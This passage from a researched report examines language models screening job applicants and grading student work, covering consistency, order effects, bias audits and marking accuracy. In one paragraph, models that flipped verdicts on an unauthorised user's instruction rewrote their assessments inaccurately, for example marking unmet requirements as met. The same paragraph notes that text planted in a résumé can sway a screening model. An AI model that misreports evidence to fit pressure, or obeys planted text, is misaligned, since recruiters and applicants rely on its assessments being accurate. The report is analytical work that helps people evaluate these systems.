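The 200 borderline applications are more informative. GPT-5.5 passed 8 of them and Opus 4.7 passed 15. In the second procedure, one copy of the model represents the applicant and another represents the employer, and they exchange messages before a decision. The copy representing the applicant can use only what is in the résumé, yet GPT-5.5 passed 50 applications this way and Opus 4.7 passed 29.

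A lower pass mark doesn't explain the difference. Gao and Jiang lowered the single-call pass mark until both procedures passed similar numbers, then looked at the borderline applications that passed in all three runs. For GPT-5.5, 43 did so under one procedure and 36 under the other, but only 24 were in both groups. So for many borderline applicants, the result depended on a software design choice they would never hear about. The study has no data on job performance, so it can't show which procedure chose better.

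### Scores, rubrics and comparisons

Roy and colleagues, whose six answer formats appeared earlier, show how much models' judgments depend on the form of the question. They wrote 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery, and asked four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to judge each of the 210 versions 20 times. Fifteen experts checked whether the versions were in the right order of strength and agreed 81% of the time on average.

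Scores showed differences between résumés that pass/fail verdicts hid. MiniMax-M3 gave a backend software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. When asked for a pass or fail, the model shortlisted every version every time, so a recruiter who saw only the verdicts would not have known that one version lacked required qualifications.

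The same score also means different things on different models. The cutoff that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that keeps a pass mark of 60 when it switches models may be changing its hiring standard without noticing.

With a rubric, the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and a recruiter can check those marks against the résumé. All four models reliably detected when a preferred qualification had been added. They were much worse at detecting when a required one had been removed, with detection rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a problem in screening because an unqualified applicant can advance when a missing qualification is marked "present", and nobody has a reason to look again.

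The models did worst when comparing résumés directly. All four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time. When shown four résumés, the models chose the strongest more often than any other, but they were most likely to choose it when it came last. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, which is good practice for measuring average accuracy but doesn't help an applicant whose résumé happens to come first.

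The finding that stated reasons diverge from decisions needs qualification. Roy and colleagues had a user or applicant without the authority to change the model's verdict tell it to do so. In all 93 cases where the verdict flipped, the reasons or the qualification assessments developed new problems, such as recording an unmet requirement as met. Only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the verdict held had such problems. The reasons were therefore usually consistent with the résumé unless the instruction had changed the verdict. Even consistent reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict, which the study did not try to establish. Text that an applicant plants in a résumé can also sway a model, so deployers should clearly mark application materials as evidence with no authority to give instructions.

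### The same applicants, screened again

The best recent evidence on whether models score the same résumé consistently comes from Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. They had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 unchanged résumés seven times each. The models rated each résumé on seven fixed criteria, and a program combined the ratings into a score out of 100. The researchers ranked the 41 to 65 applicants for each job and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score.

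| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in one résumé's score (standard deviation) | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |
| "Fit" or "not fit" labels that differed from the résumé's usual label | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Shortlist places that changed hands in a typical run | 29.6% | 18.3% |

The shortlists look unstable even though the labels, which come from the same scores, look stable. Most applicants score far enough from the pass mark that a few points don't change their label. Applicants around fifth place have similar scores, so a few points can decide which of them gets an interview. With GPT-6 Luna, an average of 1.5 of the five shortlist places went to someone else on any given run. Part of this turnover comes from ties, because a rubric with few levels gives many applicants the same total.

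These models accept only the default temperature when their reasoning is switched on, so it can't be lowered. In the same study, only 2.9% of shortlist places changed for JEV, a specialised model that returns probabilities for preset answers and writes no text.

Real applicants also vary in how they present the same experience. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates in four ways that kept the facts the same, such as turning bullet points into paragraphs or adding the jumble that appears when software extracts text from a PDF. Across six small open models, 28% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates came out differently. Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the six, changed 30% of its comparisons. These models are older and far weaker than the best current ones,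 and the count includes changes to or from a tie, so the figures are no guide to how a frontier model would do.

### Interviews and personality tests

There is less evidence on interviews, and most of it is indirect. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts and a language model rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Agreement between two experts was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using a model as an additional rater, but it also shows that any single rating, from an expert or the model, is uncertain.

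*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings with 2,400 human judgements of excerpts from research interviews. The model's agreement with the typical human rating averaged 0.74, and fell to 0.71 and 0.67 when the researchers reworded the prompts. The results could be quite different for real hiring interviews, because applicants, unlike research participants, are competing for something and may have rehearsed. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes an experiment in which two older models scored transcripts from India and the UK differently, apparently because of how people spoke.

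Models may also be too lenient to reject applicants. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave nine models the answers of nine candidates to a 216-item personality questionnaire for software engineers and asked each model for a hiring recommendation on each candidate. None of the 81 recommendations was "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave all nine candidates the top rating.

That result may not show leniency, because perhaps none of the nine candidates deserved rejection. Eight were themselves language models told to answer in whatever way would most impress an employer, and the ninth was a set of reference answers that the researchers treated as what companies want. The study does suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-5 barely distinguished between candidates on this task, though each gave only one verdict per candidate. Not all models are lenient, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 rejected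 every weak applicant in Gao and Jiang's test. But MiniMax-M3 was willing to shortlist an engineer who lacked three required skills, which is better evidence than this study that some models are lenient when asked only for a verdict.

None of these studies checks a model's scores against how people later performed at work. They test whether a model reads a document correctly, applies stated criteria or agrees with human raters. A screener needs to do all of that, but a model that did it perfectly could still pick the wrong people if the job description listed the wrong requirements. Supporting the claim that a language model "predicts job performance" would require a study that tracked people's performance after they were hired.

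### When every employer uses the same model

A model that misjudges an applicant can repeat the mistake at every employer that uses it, whereas a human recruiter's mistake affects the applicant at one firm. Suppose the same people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects 60% of them. If the employers decide independently, about 8% of applicants (0.6⁵) will be rejected by all five. If they all use the same model with the same criteria, and it gives the same answer each time, 60% will be rejected by all five. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) described this concern and suggested that it would arise even if employers used different systems that shared components.

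*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

Employers that use different models can still reject many of the same applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models tended to be wrong about the same résumés, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. The researchers then simulated a market in which every firm advertises the same job and interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When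 the firms used a mixture of the models, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, and an algorithm for each position either recommended them or didn't. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is more than chance would produce. The paper compares this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions by employers would produce.

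These algorithms were not language models, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, which makes the outcomes more correlated than a fresh résumé for each job would. The study also didn't measure whether the games predict performance, so some repeated rejections may have been correct. Each of 939 applicants scored by 495 of the algorithms was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people apply for far fewer jobs, and in a simulation with more realistic choices, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

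A serious counterargument is that employers have a set number of jobs to fill, so if they all want the same people, most will be turned down and make offers further down the list. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving each simulated firm one vacancy and letting applicants choose between offers. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because those the model favoured had more offers to choose from. Firms did worse, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired than under the other arrangements that used language models.

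The argument shows that a shared model need not reduce the number of people in work, but the same people could still be rejected repeatedly. An applicant in Behm's position gains nothing when someone else has more offers to choose from, and applying to more firms won't help much if each application gets the same wrong answer. Employers can reduce the risk by having people read a random sample of the applications the model marked down, which would also give them some evidence about its mistakes.

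### Choosing a format and a level of precision

If the requester doesn't specify a format, the model should assess each résumé separately against the job's requirements and quote the line that supports each finding. Separate assessment avoids the order effects that Roy and colleagues found, and quotations help a recruiter catch a claimed qualification that isn't in the résumé. The models in that study often failed to notice when an applicant lacked a requirement, so the model should recheck each required qualification and write "no evidence found" where it can't quote anything.

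A model should avoid giving only a pass or fail. If the requester insists on comparing two applicants directly, a deployer can run the comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the model's choice changes. A model that gets both résumés only once can't run that check, but it can assess each applicant against the criteria before choosing.

The right scale for a score is less clear. Scores out of 100 picked up differences that coarser categories missed, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers general tasks outside hiring, found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. A sensible compromise is to rate each criterion from 0 to 5 and let the deployer weight the criteria. This makes the judgement easier to check but not necessarily more stable, since Ul Haq and colleagues used a similar rubric and their shortlists still changed from run to run.

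A ranking is misleadingly precise when the gaps between applicants are smaller than the variation in a single applicant's score from run to run. Suppose two applicants average 74 and 71 over many runs. With GPT-6 Luna's variation of 4.1 points, a single run would put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time, assuming the variation is independent and roughly bell-shaped. GPT-6.1 Sol would get the order wrong about 7% of the time. Averaging seven runs reduces GPT-6 Luna's error rate to about 9%, but if the model misreads one of the résumés in the same way each time, the average will be wrong too.

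A ranking is also misleading when the evidence doesn't support any order. If two applicants meet the same requirements and differ only in how fluently they describe their work, the model should call them equal, unless the job requires writing. It should do the same when applicants have different strengths and the job description doesn't specify which matters more. The recruiter has to make that choice, and a model that scores them 82 and 81 makes it for him without disclosing it.

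*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), which reports on a tool for academic hiring committees, suggests using the model only to decide which applications people read first. This is a good use of an imperfect ranking if people read every application, because a committee usually reads in an arbitrary order anyway and reads the last applications when it is most tired. But if the committee stops after the first 40 of 150, it has rejected the other 110 on the basis of the model's ranking alone.

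Suppose the recruiter who uploaded 80 résumés asks for a shortlist of ten without the age filter. Six applicants clearly meet every requirement, and nine more are equally strong, each lacking a different preferred skill. The model should name the six, say that the other nine are tied for the last four places, and list the skill each one lacks so that the recruiter can decide which matters most. If his software accepts only scores, the model can give the nine the same score, and the deployer will have to choose how to break the tie.

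## How well models grade students' work

A grade is easier to check than a hiring decision because a second examiner can mark the same script, but two examiners often disagree. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses, where 1 is a perfect match. It is therefore fairer to compare a model with another human marker than with a perfect one.

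Teachers ask models to mark answers against a known solution, score essays with a rubric, and comment on work without grading it. Models are most reliable at marking answers against a known solution and much less reliable at scoring essays. There is little evidence about how well they comment on work without grading it.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of scripts on which two markers give the same mark. It treats a one-mark gap and a ten-mark gap alike, and two markers who give nearly everyone a B will often agree whatever they read. Most essay-scoring studies therefore report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large gaps more heavily and corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The formula, which *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) sets out in full, is:

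QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over every pair of marks that the two markers could give. O is the number of scripts that got that pair, and E is the number expected to get it if each marker gave each mark the same number of times but assigned the marks at random. The weight w is the square of the difference between the two marks.

Suppose a teacher and a model each mark 100 essays from 1 to 4.

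| Teacher's mark | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Model gives 3 | Model gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The teacher and the model disagree on 20 essays, each time by one mark, so the top sum is 20 × 1² = 20. The bottom sum uses the disagreements expected by chance. For example, the teacher gives a 1 to 20 of the 100 essays and the model gives a 4 to 20, so chance would produce 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 essays with that pair of marks. Each has a weight of 3² = 9, so the pair adds 4 × 9 = 36. Adding up every pair gives 210, so QWK is 1 − 20/210, or 0.90.

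*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes any QWK above 0.80 as "very good", and the model's is 0.90. But if the pass mark is 3, the model fails 10 students whom the teacher passed and passes 10 whom she failed, a third of the 60 students she placed just above or just below the line. If half of these 20 disagreements were between marks 1 and 2 and the other half between marks 3 and 4, with the same totals for each mark, QWK would still be 0.90, but the model would pass and fail the same students as the teacher. A school that cares about who passes therefore needs to count errors at the pass mark separately.

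Human markers also put some students on the wrong side of a pass mark. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reports research suggesting that many thousands of pupils in England could have passed if senior examiners had decided their grades.

### Marking against a known answer

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), open-weight models marked two computer-science exams that two people had also marked. On one exam, worth 35 marks (114 scripts), the two people differed by about 2.8 marks on average. In one setup, five models differed from each person by only 2.2 to 2.5. On the other exam, worth about 65 marks (208 scripts), the people differed by about 5.2 marks, and the models differed from each of them by about 4 to 4.5.

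This doesn't prove that the models marked better than the people. A marker who keeps to moderate marks will be fairly close to both a generous colleague and a harsh one, even if he misses what is good or bad in a script.

Results in physics are similar. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models ranked students' answers to structured questions much as people did, and that the models' errors were often close to the range of human disagreement. The models did well where the criteria matched something visible in the answer, such as a correct unit. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5's marks had a concordance of 0.81 with a human marker's, where 1 would mean identical marks.

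Older results are much worse. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to the same ten questions. Without extra training for the task, even GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 did far worse than a baseline from 2012. Current models may well do better, but it is harder to dismiss Hardy's finding that how difficult people found a question to mark had no detectable effect on how well the models marked it. Some of the easiest questions for people were the hardest for models, so a teacher can't rely on her own sense of a question's difficulty to decide whether a model can mark it.

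### Scoring essays with a rubric

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of essay scoring and found QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97, with most studies reporting more than 0.30. For comparison, *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* reports that two human raters reached 0.745 on a large set of American school essays. Most of the 65 studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and 55 involved language-learning tasks. Only seven covered essays in subjects such as physics, where the marker also has to judge whether the content is right.

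Corsi and colleagues provide more recent evidence on subject essays. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities that already had official marks out of 100. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the rest. UK universities group marks into degree classes, with a First at 70 and above, an upper second in the 60s and a lower second in the 50s. The ranges below cover the three models.

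| University (assignments tested) | QWK | Average gap from the official mark | Same degree class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (106) | 0.48–0.61 | 5.0–6.3 marks | 55–62% |
| Nottingham (138) | 0.35–0.41 | 5.1–5.9 marks | 48–57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan (364) | 0.28–0.33 | 8.3–8.6 marks | 34–37% |

At Cambridge, the best model's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the official marks, well within the range for pairs of human markers. At the other two universities, the highest correlations were 0.46 and 0.43, just below that range. The comparison is rough because each assignment had only one official mark and the human range comes from older studies.

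The models used the same prompts at every university, apart from details such as its name and criteria, but a good result at Cambridge would not have reliably predicted a good one at Manchester. Differences in the mix of strong and weak students explain only about an eighth of the gap in average error between those two universities. The best model also depends on the measure. At Cambridge, GPT-5.4 had a much higher QWK than Gemini (0.61 against 0.48), but Gemini put slightly more students in the right degree class.

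Some essay tasks may have no consistent human mark for a model to match. In the physics study, human markers agreed poorly on short essays, and the models could reproduce the overall spread of marks without distinguishing stronger essays from weaker ones. A school that compared only the averages and the spread would wrongly conclude that the models had marked well.

### Feedback without a grade

Feedback is harder to test than marking because two teachers can write different, equally useful comments on the same essay. A model may also give the right mark but the wrong reasons for it. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* suggests that training on numerical ratings makes models more sensitive to scores than to the justifications for them.

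Hardy prints feedback that ChatGPT gave on a third-grader's story. Under capitalisation, ChatGPT listed "youre" and "alein's", spelling mistakes it had already listed under spelling. A teacher would spot the mistake at once, but an eight-year-old might look for missing capitals.

A comment is still less risky than a grade. A student can check it against the essay and ignore it if it is wrong, and a poor comment on a draft doesn't go on anyone's record.

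### Recurring faults in marking

The best-documented fault is that models bunch their marks too close to the middle of the scale. When the official marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only about 3 on average. Assignments with an official mark below 50 got 11.6 marks too many, and Firsts got 11.9 too few. At that rate, a student whose essay deserved 75 would get about 63 and drop a degree class.

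Part of this would also happen with two human markers, because an exceptionally high mark from one examiner is partly luck and a second examiner will tend to give a lower one. But the models' marks were also less spread out than the official marks at every university, and luck in the official marks doesn't explain that.

Bunching is hard to correct. Telling the models to avoid it improved none of the three and made Claude less accurate. Stretching the marks out afterwards restored the spread but increased the average error, because it also magnified the mistakes. Averaging the three models didn't help much, since all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, when independent errors would do so on 19%. As with résumés, agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. The three agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the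 human markers.

A model can also be consistently too severe or too lenient. All three models were too severe on average, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks depending on the model and the university. A deployer that has measured a constant error can correct it. Adding 3.9 marks to each of Claude's scores cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Severity also depends partly on the grading policy. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) compares six models under a baseline policy and a more liberal one. A teacher who wants to give credit for a sound method with a wrong final answer should tell the model so.

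Marks changed less from run to run than résumé scores did in the tests described earlier. Corsi and colleagues set the temperature to zero and had each model mark 165 assignments five times. The degree class changed between runs for about 1% of assignments with the most stable model and about 13% with the least stable. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) uses a similar design, with three models scoring 996 science answers in three separate runs. A school could run the same kind of test on a few dozen old scripts.

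Prompt wording can affect a model's accuracy more than chance does. Across 27 versions of the marking prompt, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

Models may also reward polished writing. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The official marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the models' combined marks correlated with 20. This gap probably overstates the problem, because averaging several models removes noise and makes such correlations easier to detect. At Nottingham, the models' marks correlated with these features no more closely than the official marks did. But earlier automated scorers could match human marks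 while rewarding long essays and sophisticated words, so it is worth checking whether models do the same. A preference for fluent prose could also disadvantage students who write in a second language.

Models are weak at grading unusual but correct answers, although none of these studies measures how often they get the grade wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) covers grading answers to open questions in general rather than students' work. It notes that a model grading without a reference answer tends to give credit for wrong answers, while one that relies only on a reference can reject a correct answer that the reference doesn't include. Young children's writing is another likely source of errors. Hardy argues that a person can often work out what a child meant by a phonetic spelling that a model has rarely or never seen.

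### The scoring failure in Massachusetts

Some American states already use automated scoring in their public tests. In Massachusetts, a fault in 2025 led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the state test, the MCAS. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state education department blamed a temporary technical issue that affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts.

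In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell noticed that some of her students' scores looked wrong in the preliminary results, which the department sends districts each year so that they can report discrepancies. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three essays. The machine's scores were off by one point on one essay and two on another, but she gave the third six out of seven where the machine had given it zero. Cognia, the testing contractor, then rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and the problem was resolved in early August.

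According to the education newsletter ClassCloud, Crocker-Roberge then read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the system had deducted points without good reason, including from children who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* describes a rubric that gives essays in grades 3 to 5 up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for standard English. It seems that missing punctuation should affect only the points for English.

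The faulty scores made up less than 0.2% of the total, so however wrong they were, they would barely have changed the test's overall agreement statistics. According to *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, which is fiercely critical of the department, people read about 10% of the essays. If that figure is right and the sample was random, people would have read about 140 of the faulty essays, yet the alarm came from a teacher who knew what her students could do. Cognia's scorer may not have been a language model, since automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s, but a fault in a language model could be just as hard to find.

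Like Massachusetts, other states rely on machines. ClassCloud cites New Jersey's education department as saying that machines alone scored about 90% of the essays on the state's tests in one recent year.

### What England's regulator allows

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* notes that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves for Gateway's qualifications.

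Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 to put more emphasis on innovation, but the rule appears unchanged. BATOD's notice, *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, states that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

The policy doesn't rule out using AI to check human marking. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, calls quality assurance a promising use of AI. An exam board could have a model mark every script after the examiner and send any with large differences between the two marks to a senior examiner. Williamson also argues that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that AI marking is valid, and that exam boards need evidence for each qualification. The results from the three universities support her argument. She doesn't settle how much human involvement would be enough if a model did the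 main marking.

Until an exam board has evidence that a model marks the board's papers well, keeping a person responsible for each mark seems the safer choice. A model that marked for a whole board would repeat its mistakes across all the candidates, much as a shared screening model does across employers. There is still some force in the objection to Ofqual's rule that human marking is unreliable too, as the GCSE English figures suggest, and that a model might treat students more consistently.

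### What a model should do when asked for a grade

A model should mark each criterion separately and quote the words that earned or lost the marks before adding up the total. In tests by Corsi and colleagues, marking by criterion was part of the best prompt for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, although Claude did better when it chose a degree class first. A better reason to mark this way is that the teacher can check the marking. For example, if the model deducts five marks because the essay "considers no counterargument", she can check the essay and find one in the fourth paragraph.

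If a teacher has asked only for comments, the model shouldn't add a grade. If she uploads 40 scripts at once, it should confirm how many it has marked. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* documents file-handling problems and sessions that hit a token limit, and giving a mark to a script the model never read would be worse than giving it no mark.

Near a grade boundary, the model should give a range and explain what the result depends on. Suppose the pass mark is 60, the rubric asks for "appropriate use of sources", and an essay uses one source very well. The model can report that the essay earns 58 if the teacher expects several sources and 62 if one is enough. The teacher can then decide how many sources to require for the whole class. This range is more useful than the model's general confidence in its mark, which Corsi and colleagues found uninformative. A deployer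 can do better still by comparing the model's marks with those of its own markers. If the two typically differ by five marks, a teacher should look at any script within five marks of a boundary.

A range won't protect the strongest and weakest students if bunching has moved their marks 12 points toward the middle. No instruction has reliably fixed the bunching, so the teacher should mark a few scripts from the top and bottom of the model's ranking herself and compare her marks with the model's.

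Sometimes the rubric doesn't fit the answer. Suppose a history question offers five marks for each of three causes of the First World War, and a student argues convincingly that two of the usual causes were really consequences of the third. Under a strict reading she gets five marks out of 15, although hers may be the best essay in the class. The model should report the five marks, say that the rubric doesn't cover this kind of argument, and quote the passage where she makes it. It shouldn't quietly invent a new criterion and award her 14, because the other students would then have been marked against a different rubric. The teacher can decide whether to accept the argument and, if so, apply the same rule to everyone.

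## Bias by name, group and writing style

A model can be accurate on average and still judge people differently because of who they appear to be. An employer can't easily detect this in its own records, since no two real applicants differ only in their names. A paired test avoids this problem by using invented applicants who differ only in their names. Social scientists ran such tests on human employers long before language models were tested this way, and the earlier results are the baseline for judging the models.

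### Human employers as the baseline

The best-known test is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each randomly given a distinctively White or Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

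Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the experiment mentioned earlier with 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Being over 40 lowered the contact rate by about 0.6 percentage points. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

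A name can suggest social class as well as race. But Kline and colleagues found no detectable difference between individual names within the same race and sex, so race is the more likely explanation for the gap.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested language models in the role of employer. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, making 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in having a White-coded or a Black-coded name. Fourteen models read every profile and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview. The study also tested thirteen of the models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs.

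GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White-coded names 2.12 points more often. Kline and colleagues report an almost identical human gap of 2.1 points, although Gao and colleagues give that human figure as 1.6. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps could easily be due to chance, given that the researchers tested 14 models.

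The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points for White-coded names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black-coded names | 2.12 points for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 points for Black-coded names | 0.18 points for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 points for Black-coded names | None detected |
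| GPT-5.4 mini | None detected | None detected |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, at 3.01 points. Given 1,000 applicants with Black-coded names and 1,000 otherwise identical applicants with White-coded names, the model would advance about 30 more of the first group. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap of all but no detectable race gap, so testing only one trait can miss bias on another.

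Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after 2023 first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. The results fit that explanation but don't test it, and they include only one model from 2023. OpenAI's models follow the pattern, going from a 2.12-point gap favouring White-coded names to a 0.61-point gap favouring Black-coded names, and then to no detectable gap. Other developers' models don't clearly follow it.

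The test conditions also limit what the results can show about real screening. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off the GPT-5 model's hidden reasoning. The panel included only smaller or cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An employer that runs a large model with its reasoning switched on can't assume that the model will behave as these did.

### McNemar's test

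The model gives both profiles the same answer in most pairs, so bias shows only in the split pairs, where one profile gets a "yes" and the other a "no". GPT-3.5 Turbo split 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs. The "yes" went to the White-coded name in 953 of these and to the Black-coded name in 443. As a share of all pairs, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

If the names made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss and each side would win about 698. McNemar's test measures how far the real counts are from an even split. With b for the wins on one side and c for the wins on the other, the statistic is:

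χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 10.83 only 0.1% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain 185.6. Four pairs share each job posting, which makes them less independent than the formula assumes. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by resampling whole postings and reached the same conclusions.

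A large test statistic shows that a gap is real, but the gap may still be small. With enough pairs, even Gemma's gender gap of 0.18 points reaches the usual 5% threshold. Small tests can miss real gaps. If a screener decides differently on the two candidates in 5% of pairs and favours one group by 0.7 points overall, a tester would need about 8,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. An employer that tries 200 pairs and finds no gap has ruled out one of 10 points or so, but not one as small as most of these models showed.

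### Why other audits reach different results

Audits reach different results partly because researchers ask models different questions. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary rather than choose whom to interview. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Each model read them once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

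Models that favour women for interviews may still suggest lower pay for them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports both patterns in the same experiment. The seven models tested, which ranged from LLaMA 2 to GPT-4, were 14% more likely overall to hire a woman than a man with an identical résumé. Most of them also suggested lower pay for women, although the average gap was under 3%. These are old models, but an employer that uses a model for both shortlisting and pay still needs to test both.

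The two studies of pay also gave the models different information. Keita and colleagues changed the descriptions in each résumé as well as the name, title and pronouns. The female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the male version a "technical" professional and "technical lead". They tested these cues separately on 300 of the résumés with four of the models. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap. An audit that changed only the name would therefore have found a smaller gap, and sometimes no significant one.

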